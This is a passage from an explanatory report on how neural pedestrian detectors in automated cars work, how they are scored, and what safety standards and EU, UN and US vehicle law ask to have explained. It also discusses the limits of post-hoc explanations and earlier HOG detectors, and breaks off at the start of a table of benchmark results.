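# Interpretability requirements for pedestrian detection in automated driving, and the risks of post-hoc explanations

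## How a car detects pedestrians and what it means to understand the detector

Pedestrian detection means finding people in a vehicle's sensor data and marking where they are. Driver-assistance systems use it to trigger emergency braking, and self-driving cars use it to plan a path around people. Most current systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example images. These networks find pedestrians more reliably than the hand-designed methods they replaced, but nobody can read them the way an engineer reads ordinary code. This makes it hard to vouch for a car's safety or work out why it hit somebody. Interpretability is the effort to understand what such a network has learned and why it produces its outputs.

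### From camera frame to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes classical driving software as a chain of modules. Sensors collect raw data. A perception module finds objects, classifies them and estimates their positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. The planner then picks a path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The detector is the part of perception that marks each object in the sensor data with a box, a class and a confidence score. A tracker between the detector and the prediction module links the boxes that belong to the same person across successive frames.

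*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator and is small enough to follow part by part. A radar unit tracks objects and measures their relative speed, which the software uses to calculate the time to collision. A camera sends images of 752 by 480 pixels to a detector from the widely used YOLO family of networks. A second network flags anomalous input. A rule engine rejects physically absurd detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, an uncertainty manager filters out further false alarms, and a brake manager signals the brakes. Most of this is plain Python that a reviewer can check line by line. The two networks can't be checked this way, and the pedestrian's safety depends heavily on one of them.

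Commercial systems have moved away from such a clear division. Waymo, the robotaxi company, once ran separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, an arrangement that its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls unmaintainable at scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one large network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The network outputs recognisable objects and embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that no engineer has given a meaning. Another network uses both to generate possible paths, and a separate layer checks those paths before the car follows them. An inspector can still examine the objects, but the paths also depend partly on numbers with no assigned meaning.

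According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi develop "end-to-end" networks that run from raw sensor data to steering commands. Waymo, which competes with them, told Axios that pure versions of this design did not meet its safety bar. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that end-to-end systems keep internal structure and differ from other designs mainly in that engineers train all of it towards the final driving behaviour. Some therefore still produce pedestrian boxes as an intermediate output, but those that don't have no separate detector output to inspect.

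### Inside the network

An image reaches the network as a grid of brightness values, or three grids if it is in colour. The basic operation on it is the convolution. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the image, and at each position the software multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* writes this as

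out[x, y] = Σᵢ Σⱼ in[x + i, y + j] · w[i, j]

where w holds the weights. One row of pixels is enough to see it work. The two-weight kernel (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Apply it to an invented row that crosses from a dark coat to a lit wall, with brightness 40, 40, 40, 90, 90, and the output is 0, 0, 50, 0. The 50 marks the edge of the coat. At dusk the wall might measure 48 instead of 90, and the same edge then yields only 8.

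Engineers used to design kernels like this by hand. Now a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors on labelled images. Each layer applies many kernels at once, passes the results through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and sends the resulting grids, called channels, to the next layer. Values in deeper layers depend on larger patches of the image. After two layers of 5-by-5 kernels, for example, each value depends on a 9-by-9 patch of pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an early study of one image network in which the first layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. The last layers of a pedestrian detector turn such patterns into boxes. The detector built in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks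 for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke et al., 2025) has three output maps, for the centres of pedestrians, their heights and offsets in position. A clean-up step then removes boxes that overlap heavily with a better one.

A convolutional layer has one weight for every combination of kernel position, input channel and output channel. A layer with 3-by-3 kernels, 256 input channels and 256 output channels therefore has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, and two such layers have more than a million.

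Even with unlimited time, a person reading the detector's weights would get stuck. A weight records how strongly one unit feeds into another, and Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a weight means nothing until someone understands the units it connects. But a unit often doesn't represent any single thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and to metal poles, and maybe to boats. If it does, the rule "if this unit is high, there is a pole" would fail on images of dog noses. One explanation for such units is that the network represents more features than it has units and spreads each feature over several of them.

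Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that patient study of a network's connections uncovers meaningful algorithms in the weights. But the general position in late 2026, as Barez and colleagues put it, is that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and their understanding of the result still lags well behind.

### Boxes, scores and errors

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 km/h at dusk when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb ahead. The detector outputs a box 24 pixels wide and 60 tall, the class "pedestrian" and a confidence of 0.60. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes confidence as a measure of how likely the assigned class is to be correct. But the network computes this number itself, so an engineer has to check against labelled data whether six in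 ten detections with a confidence of 0.60 really are pedestrians.

In the benchmark from *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, a person who appears 60 pixels tall is about 30 metres from the camera. Feifel and colleagues put the stopping distance from 30 km/h at 22 metres: 12 for braking on a fairly slippery road, 4 travelled during 0.4 seconds of processing, and 6 in fixed allowances. The hypothetical car therefore has about 8 metres to spare, or roughly one second at that speed.

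Whether it uses that second depends partly on the confidence threshold below which software normally discards detections. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, tests thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The software keeps the dusk detection at 0.5 but discards it at 0.75, so the planner receives nothing even though the network has computed the same thing in both cases.

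To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by people. They measure agreement by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the dusk box has the right size but lies 4 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 20 × 60 = 1,200 pixels, the total is 1,440 + 1,440 − 1,200 = 1,680, and the ratio is 0.71. This counts as a hit, since the usual threshold is 0.5. If the box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the ratio falls to 0.41, and the benchmark records two errors, a false alarm for the unmatched detection and a missed pedestrian for the unmatched person.

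Lowering the confidence threshold reduces misses and raises false alarms, so neither figure means much alone. The standard summary, which Dollár and colleagues set out, is the log-average miss rate. It takes the share of pedestrians missed at nine fixed rates of false alarms, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and averages the logarithms:

log-average miss rate = exp( (1/9) · Σ log(miss rate) )

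A lower score is better. *SecMLOps* (2026), which uses a pedestrian detector as its test case, still calls this the most popular measure for the task. The measure holds the number of false alarms per image fixed because a car can tolerate only so many, however crowded the street is.

To simplify the average, use three false-alarm rates instead of nine. Suppose detector A misses 40%, 20% and 10% of pedestrians at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 false alarms per image. The cube root of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 is 0.2, so A scores 20%. Detector B misses 20% at every rate and also scores 20%. In a car tuned to accept one false alarm per image, B misses twice as many people as A.

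Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and found that two ways of scoring them ranked the designs differently. One was the standard score. The other covered only clearly visible people within the 22-metre stopping distance and counted only false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian. The design that came second on the standard score came last on the restricted one, and the design that came last on the standard score was close to the best. They classified 1,269 people in the usual test set as distant and 348 as nearby, so a good standard score can come largely from detecting pedestrians the car is in no danger of hitting soon.

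### What counts as understanding

People who ask to understand a detector can want different things. One person wants to follow the computation from the pixels to the score of 0.60. Another wants to know what in the image produced that particular box and why its score was no higher. A third wants to know when the detector will miss people and may not care about the mechanism.

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the usual terms for the first two wishes, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and Lipton divides it into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training method well enough to prove, for instance, that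 it converges to a unique solution.

A typical detector meets none of these criteria. Running the 589,824-weight layer from above over a 40-by-40 grid takes about 944 million multiplications, which would take a person 30 years at one per second. Decomposability fails when a unit responds to unrelated things, as the one for dog noses and poles does. Lipton also warns against assuming that older kinds of model pass, since a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network. This report therefore calls a model interpretable if a person can follow and check the model's own computation, or a stated part of it.

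A post-hoc explanation of a model's output comes from a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. The explanation may be a sentence, a set of similar training images, or a heat map marking the pixels said to have influenced the output. This approach appeals to manufacturers because they can keep their most accurate detector and add the explanation afterwards.

Engineers may need neither to predict when a detector will fail. They can test it by distance, lighting and occlusion and restrict its use to conditions where it does well. Fraunhofer suggests limits such as people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall and 3 to 50 metres away. But these tests can miss problems that the test data doesn't cover. Lipton imagines a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn that orange means basketball and still score well on held-out images from the same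 source. Testing it on more of these images would not expose the mistake, but knowing that it relied on colour would.

That argument only works if the explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language software, separates two properties that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose most of the 0.60 in the dusk case came from a lamp post beside the pedestrian, because many people in the training images stood near lamp posts. An explanation that highlights the head and legs would be wrong but would satisfy almost any reviewer. One that highlights the lamp post would look silly but would help the engineer see what to fix.

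An explanation can be unfaithful to the model it describes without anyone intending to deceive. A text generator trained on explanations written by people learns to produce text that resembles them, but nothing in that training compares the text with the model being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. There is also no settled way to detect one. Engineers can inspect all of the model's arithmetic, but they cannot simply look up which part of it amounts to "the reason." *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and that the results can vary with the task and the model.

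How faithful an explanation must be depends on who uses it. A safety driver, who supervises the car and must take over immediately if it makes a mistake, has about a second to react in the dusk case. A warning that the detector is weak in this light might help the driver, but an analysis of pixels would not. A developer has more time and can tolerate an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because they can easily test a suspicion about lamp posts with new images.

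A crash investigator needs a faithful account of one event, which is often a missed detection. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, ran a detector on 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each of two driving datasets, with the confidence threshold at just 0.001. It found 4,386 in one and 4,747 in the other. The study had to exclude the rest, 27% and 21%, because its explanation methods need a detection to explain. The detector was small and had no special training for driving, so a production system should miss fewer pedestrians, but these methods would still be unable to explain the misses.

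An assessor, who judges whether the car is safe enough to use, needs predictions of the detector's behavior that hold across all the conditions the car will meet, but an explanation of a single detection covers only one frame. If the manufacturer offers explanations as part of the evidence that safety standards and vehicle law call for, the assessor also needs some proof that they match how the detector works.

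## What safety standards and vehicle law ask to have explained

The vehicle laws discussed here require a manufacturer to show that the car is safe, mainly through driving tests and records of how the company works. None of them requires the pedestrian detector to be interpretable. Engineering standards go further into causes, requiring engineers to work out what could make the detector fail and how that failure would affect braking. An explanation of the detector can serve as evidence under either the laws or the standards, but it is much less clear what it has to contain.

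### Faults, weaknesses and chains of causes

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most here. Manufacturers commonly cite them as proof of good practice, though they aren't laws. ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as designed but still aren't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

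Suppose the car in the invented dusk example fails to brake. If a loose connector cut off the camera, the cause is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262. If the camera and computer worked properly, but the software discarded the detection because the detector's confidence of 0.60 was below the 0.75 threshold, there was no malfunction and the failure falls under ISO 21448. The dusk and the dark coat together are then a triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off a weakness in the system.

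Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, searched these documents for clauses that call for some kind of explanation. They found that ISO 21448 requires triggering conditions to be enumerated and distinguishes known ones from unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property and describes how an AI failure unfolds. A triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which produces an error in the AI component, and the error can then spread through the rest of the AI system. Other clauses require engineers to identify those errors, faults and insufficiencies in their safety analysis.

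In the dusk case, fading light might reduce the contrast at the edge of the coat and lower the detector's score to 0.60. The threshold would then remove the detection, the planner would receive no pedestrian, and the car wouldn't brake. An engineer can check much of this without examining the network's weights, by varying the light on a test track, logging the scores and counting the misses. These tests show why the car fails at dusk well enough to fix it or restrict its use, but not how the network turns pixels into a score of 0.60.

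ISO/PAS 8800 lists some techniques for causal analysis, including causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with probabilities attached, and counterfactual analysis, which examines what would have happened if something had been different. But Priyadershi and colleagues note that safety standards generally describe the outcome they require and leave the method open. A manufacturer could therefore do the causal analysis without making the detector itself interpretable.

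### What a European inspector can check

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. Unlike the ISO documents, it is binding, and it contains figures for pedestrians.

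At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For people who may suddenly start to cross, the regulation sets a minimum time to collision, above which the car has to avoid them. The values in the regulation follow from

minimum time = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

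where v is the car's speed relative to the person, β is its maximum deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, this gives 0.69 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, which is a distance of about 8 metres. The pedestrian in the dusk example is 30 metres away, or 3.6 seconds, so the car clearly has to avoid them.

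Feifel and colleagues' 22-metre stopping distance rests on more cautious assumptions than this rule does, and a car that performed as they assumed would fail to meet the rule whenever somebody stepped out between about 8 and 22 metres ahead. The regulation also applies these limits "independently of environmental conditions", so a manufacturer can't use dusk as an excuse for missing them. It can depart from the standard figures, but it then has to document its own and show that they leave no unreasonable risk.

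An inspector applying these limits only needs to see whether the car hits the pedestrian. The test result would be the same whether the threshold was too high or the detector had learned to look for lamp posts.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to list every "input and sensed variable", define its working range and describe how it affects the system's behaviour. In SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, an engineer could explain in a few lines how the time to collision affects the decision to brake. But SMIRK's camera image has 360,960 pixels (752 × 480), and the effect of each one depends on the others, so nobody could write a useful description pixel by pixel. Because the regulation doesn't specify the level of detail, the manufacturer could instead treat the whole image as one variable and write that the detector uses it to find pedestrians. That description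 would be true, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from it.

The manufacturer of an automated driving system (ADS) must also show how it "determined the realisation of the ADS logic" during development. That phrase fits hand-written rules better than weights set by training. A separate analysis must cover situations in which the system does not understand its surroundings or misinterprets them, and the decisions that lead to emergency manoeuvres. The regulation gives missed detections as an example of a weakness that can create a hazard without any fault.

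Authorities then spot-check whether the argument behind the safety concept is "understandable and logical". This is probably the closest the regulation comes to requiring interpretability, but it only requires that people can understand the argument. A manufacturer could satisfy the inspector with a clear argument based on test results, limits on where the car may drive and a second sensor, even if nobody understood the network.

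A footnote also suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death per ten million hours) for the vehicle as a whole, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

Once on the road, the vehicle must record events such as the start of emergency braking, a detected collision or a system failure, along with the time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. Camera images and detector scores aren't on the 2022 list. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the car passes close by without hitting them, there may be no emergency braking or collision to record.

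The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment removed the cap on how many self-parking vehicles manufacturers can have approved. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reports that the wider small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type in the EU each year.

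### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. It held two votes on identical sets of rules because countries belong to two different agreements, according to an AFP report in the Korea Herald. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China aren't party to that agreement and voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

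The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027. Reports in June that this would take about a month were wrong.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) sets out manufacturers' main duties. They must run an audited safety management system, a set of company processes for managing safety from design to retirement. They must show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible. They must also monitor vehicles in service, report on their performance and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data.

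All this goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority then reviews the case.

These rules make detection a general duty. Under a draft of the 1998-agreement version, quoted by the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant" to driving. Sidley adds that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. So it has no equivalent of the EU's 60 km/h figure for crossing pedestrians and doesn't require an interpretable model.

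The choice was deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). This gives explanations a larger potential role than they have under the EU's numerical limits. A track test shows directly whether a car hits the dummy. When an assessor instead has to judge whether a body of evidence supports the claim that the car reliably detects pedestrians, a manufacturer might well include heat maps or a list of influential features, and the assessor has to decide how well they support that claim.

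Detailed guidance could help, but it isn't finished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. The guidance also can't fill every gap, because its May draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), offers explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations".

The forum has discussed AI separately since at least 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends validating AI systems before deployment and renewing certification if an update significantly changes a certified function. The drafters first called the text a resolution, then downgraded it to guidance because of its "current level of maturity". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), the draft global rules also include a statement on AI, which associations of carmakers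 and parts suppliers proposed to clarify in December 2025. Further amendments to the rules are due by January 2029.

### The AI Act and the United States

The EU's AI Act looks like a more promising source of an interpretability requirement. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the people who deploy them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. A pedestrian detector that controls the brakes seems very high-risk.

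But the Act's high-risk duties apply to carmakers only indirectly. As adopted in 2024, the Act places vehicle approval law in Section B of its Annex I, a list of products that stay under their own sector's legislation. The Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so a future version of Regulation 2022/1426 could include something like the transparency requirement, adapted for driving.

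The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, doesn't seem to have brought cars any closer to being covered by the Act. It took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk obligations, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Besides the AI Act, the amendment's title names only the regulations on aviation and machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. That puts machinery under sector law, much like cars.

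The United States voted for the UN rules, but they don't automatically become American law. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each country is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text, and if it concludes that it can't, it notifies the UN forum in writing.

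NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists safety cases, verification and behavioural abilities among the possible chapters. The agency also plans to extend and modify its requirement that companies report crashes, under a notice titled *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

In 2024, NHTSA issued federal standard No. 127, which covers pedestrian emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. The 2024 version requires automatic braking for pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, and its tests measure whether the car avoids contact. As with the European limits, a car can pass with any kind of detector.

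### Turning a clause into a test

Engineers can learn little from a standard's wording about which explanations would satisfy it. Priyadershi and colleagues tried to make that wording testable by deriving 19 criteria for the evidence that a safety case needs. They drew the criteria from the three ISO documents and AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning.

They spread the criteria over seven stages in a system's life: four for identifying hazards, two for setting safety requirements, three for managing data, one for developing the model, two for verifying it, three for monitoring it in use and four for investigating incidents. They turned the cause-and-effect passage in ISO/PAS 8800, for instance, into the criterion that an explanation must contain "a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour". "Directed" means that the path shows what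 leads to what.

They then scored six explanation methods as satisfying, partly satisfying or failing each criterion. They judged whether a method's type of output could satisfy the criterion at all, however well the method was implemented.

| Method | What it produces | Satisfied | Partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A graph of causes with estimated effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
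| Causal tracing | A traced path from cause to effect | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would have changed the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of input features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | A written action, target and reason from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | A heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at each stage, they gave two points for a satisfied criterion, one for a partly satisfied one and none for a failure. They then took the best score from the two causal methods at the top of the table, subtracted the best score from the other four, and divided by the maximum:

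gap = (best causal score − best other score) / maximum score

Hazard identification has four criteria, each worth up to 2 points, for a maximum of 8. The explanation should contain a directed chain, quantify each effect, distinguish causes from correlations, and list the triggering conditions. A structural causal model satisfies all four and scores 8. Counterfactual explanation, the best of the other methods, scores 3, which leaves a gap of 62.5% of the maximum.

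Priyadershi and colleagues treat causal methods as necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50% each. At the other four stages, causal methods have no advantage. Heat maps are admissible only for verification, and SHAP only for verification and safety requirements.

### Why a ranking cannot supply a chain

SHAP divides a model's output among its input features and reports how much each contributed. Its poor score matters because SHAP was the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explainable driving that Priyadershi and colleagues cite.

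An invented SHAP result for the dusk detection might rank the contrast of the coat first, the lamp post second and the height of the figure third. However accurately those values were calculated, the list wouldn't show whether the fading light lowered the contrast, whether the low contrast lowered the score, or what the planner did afterwards.

The order of a list can also mislead someone who reads the items as causes. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians near lit street lamps and 5% near unlit ones, and the whole difference is due to darkness, because the lamps come on only after dark. Switching the lamps on at noon would leave the miss rate at 5%, and redesigning the detector to cope with lamps would not reduce the misses.

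The computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality separates these questions. The log shows an association, how often misses occur when the lamps are lit. The engineer needs to know the effect of an intervention, what would happen if somebody switched the lamps on. Pearl writes the effect of an intervention with a "do" operator, as in E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected value of Y if someone sets X to x. Data on association generally can't determine this value without assumptions about what causes what. Pearl's scheme also has a level for counterfactuals, such as whether the car would have braked for this particular pedestrian if the lamps had been off.

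Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, GradCAM and written reasoning traces at the level of association. That seems slightly too strict for SHAP, because some versions work roughly by altering part of an image, running the detector again and measuring how the score changes, which is an intervention on the detector's input. But SHAP still covers only the step from image to score. A chain from triggering condition to hazard must also include the dusk that made the image dark and the vehicle's failure to brake, and SHAP's calculation includes neither.

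### How much weight the rubric can bear

The argument's weakest point is probably its reading of the word "causal". Priyadershi and colleagues read the cause-and-effect clauses in Pearl's sense, but acknowledge that engineers also use the word for a well-reasoned account of why something fails. On that looser reading, a diagram drawn by experienced engineers and backed by track tests might satisfy the clauses without a structural causal model. The researchers concede that other readings would favour particular methods less. Their criteria on effect sizes and on separating causes from coincidences also go beyond the literal text of the clauses, and naturally favour causal methods.

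They also did the scoring themselves. They checked that all three verdicts hold if any single score moves by one step, which shrinks the hazard-identification gap to 50% at worst. That protects against an isolated mistake, but it wouldn't help much if the whole team shared a generous view of causal models, because many scores would then shift together. They propose to have two or three outside raters score the methods blind, and promise to downgrade any verdict that the raters contest.

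All four disclose that they work at NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated driving. The rubric doesn't depend on any NVIDIA product, and it's hard to see how its verdicts would favour one. But a supplier has an interest in how assessors read these standards, which is another reason to want the outside scores.

An admissible explanation can also be false. A structural causal model with misplaced arrows would still score 8 out of 8 for hazard identification, because the rubric scores only the type of output. In a trial on real driving clips, Priyadershi and colleagues found a causal path in their own fitted model for only four of seven kinds of image disturbance at the standard statistical threshold, and for three at a stricter one. They accept that a simpler comparison can be more useful in practice when the causal model is weak, as long as nobody presents the comparison as the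 causal evidence the standard requires.

One can accept the whole rubric without concluding that the detector should be interpretable. Engineers fit a structural causal model from outside, using data on conditions, inputs and behaviour, without changing the detector. In this report's terms, the causal model is a post-hoc explanation, and the assessor still needs proof that it is faithful.

### Whether testing behaviour is enough

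In November 2026, Eriksson found that EU law tests how automated vehicles behave but leaves the opacity of their software unresolved. The pedestrian limits in Regulation 2022/1426 fit that description. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should go further. Sanchi, in a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, wants explainability to be a foundation.

Much of this depends on how well tests can cover the conditions a car will meet. Inspectors can't try every combination of light, clothing, posture and background. If they knew what a detector relies on, they could see which test is missing, as with Lipton's orange basketballs. This is a good argument for Sanchi's side.

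But a legal duty to explain could easily make things worse on its own, because a manufacturer could meet it with heat maps that are plausible but unfaithful. The duty would need to include a test of faithfulness, and none of the provisions described above sets one.

Someone writing requirements now can ask for something narrower. For each known triggering condition, the manufacturer could vary the condition, measure how the miss rate changes, and record what the planner and brakes do as a result. For the dusk case, the manufacturer would film the same pedestrian in the same coat as the light fades, and report the light level at which the software starts to discard the detection. An assessor could repeat the measurement, which isn't possible when an explanation is supported only by its plausibility.

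## Why readable pedestrian detectors gave way to neural networks

Engineers have built pedestrian detectors that a person can at least partly read. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), by Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, introduced the best known, usually called HOG. It turns a piece of an image into 3,780 numbers by a fixed procedure and computes a weighted sum of them. By 2017, every leading pedestrian detector used convolutional networks, according to the survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*. The networks replaced hand-designed detectors because they missed fewer people, although the hand-designed detectors had become hard to read well before then.

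### Counting edges in a window

The HOG detector examines one window at a time, 64 pixels wide and 128 tall. At each pixel, it measures how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction. It then divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and, for each cell, adds up the strength of the edges in each of nine directions, 20 degrees apart. A cell on the side of someone's leg has a high total for vertical edges and low totals for the other directions.

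The software next groups the cells into blocks of two by two. Neighbouring blocks overlap, because each one starts a single cell further along, so the window has room for 7 blocks across and 15 down. Each block has four cells with nine totals each:

7 × 15 × 4 × 9 = 3,780

Within a block, the software divides the 36 totals by their combined length, the square root of the sum of their squares. This step makes the detector tolerant of poor light. Suppose a block has only two non-zero totals, 30 and 40. Their length is 50, and the division gives 0.6 and 0.8. In the invented dusk example, fading light weakened the edge of the coat from 50 to 8. If both totals shrink by that factor, to 4.8 and 6.4, their length is 8 and the results are still 0.6 and 0.8. (The original method also caps large values, which this example leaves out.)

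A linear classifier then computes the score:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₇₈₀x₃₇₈₀

Here the x's are the 3,780 numbers, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Training sets the weights so that windows with a pedestrian score high and other windows score low, with as wide a gap between the scores as possible. To find people of different sizes, the software resizes the image and slides the same window across it again. The window suits a person about 96 pixels tall, so the software would have to enlarge the image by a factor of 1.6 to fit the 60-pixel pedestrian at dusk.

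### What an engineer can and can't read

Each weight in this detector corresponds to a known position and edge direction in the window. If a lamp post gets a high score, an engineer can list all 3,780 products and see which cells raised it. Doing the multiplications by hand at one per second would take 63 minutes, compared with 30 years for the single network layer described earlier. In Lipton's terms, the classifier is decomposable and, given enough time, close to simulatable.

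But knowing which cells raised the score doesn't explain why the detector mistakes a lamp post for a person. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, tried to explain such errors by turning HOG numbers back into pictures. The conversion can't be exact because many images produce the same numbers, so they learned about a thousand small picture elements, each paired with its HOG pattern, from roughly a million samples. To picture a window, their software approximates its HOG numbers as a mixture of a few patterns, then mixes the paired picture elements in the same proportions.

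They applied this to the most confident false alarms of a well-known detector that adds movable parts to HOG. In the reconstructed pictures, a patch of lake that the detector had marked as a car did look like a car, and the false detections of people looked like people. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that HOG had discarded the information that distinguished these false alarms from real cars and people, so a better learning algorithm or more training images would be unlikely to fix the errors. A later version, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), limits this conclusion to "these particular failures" and notes that detectors make many other types of errors.

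They also had people do the detector's job. Groups of 25 online workers judged pictures reconstructed from the HOG features of about 5,000 windows per category. For most categories, they ranked the windows as well as the detector did or better. They did slightly worse than the detector on the person category, perhaps because humans readily see people in abstract drawings. When workers saw the original photographs of chairs instead, they were almost perfect, so HOG had evidently discarded much of the information a viewer needs.

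"HOGgles: Visualizing Object Detection Features" shows a photograph of a man in a dark room beside an image reconstructed from the photograph's HOG features. The wall behind him, a chair and a lamp post become visible in the reconstruction. HOG divides the strength of each edge by the overall strength of the edges around it, which makes a faint coat easier to detect at dusk but also strengthens every other faint edge nearby.

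Even specialists couldn't see this in the usual diagrams of HOG, which draw each cell as a small star of lines. Computer vision PhD students identified 23% of objects from those diagrams, while ordinary workers identified 38% from the reconstructed pictures. Guessing would give 5%. But the pictures are post-hoc explanations, and part of what they show comes from the learned picture elements. The same technique often colours grass and sky correctly, although HOG doesn't record colour. So a detector with fully readable arithmetic still needed a separate procedure to explain its mistakes, and that procedure could add things that weren't in the detector.

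### Fewer misses and less to read

Dollár and colleagues built the Caltech benchmark from about ten hours of driving around Los Angeles, and researchers can use it to compare detectors from across a decade. Its usual test, the "reasonable" setting, covers people at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35% of their body hidden, which would include the dusk pedestrian. All figures below are log-average miss rates on the benchmark's original labels.

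| Detector | Method | Training images | Miss rate | Source |
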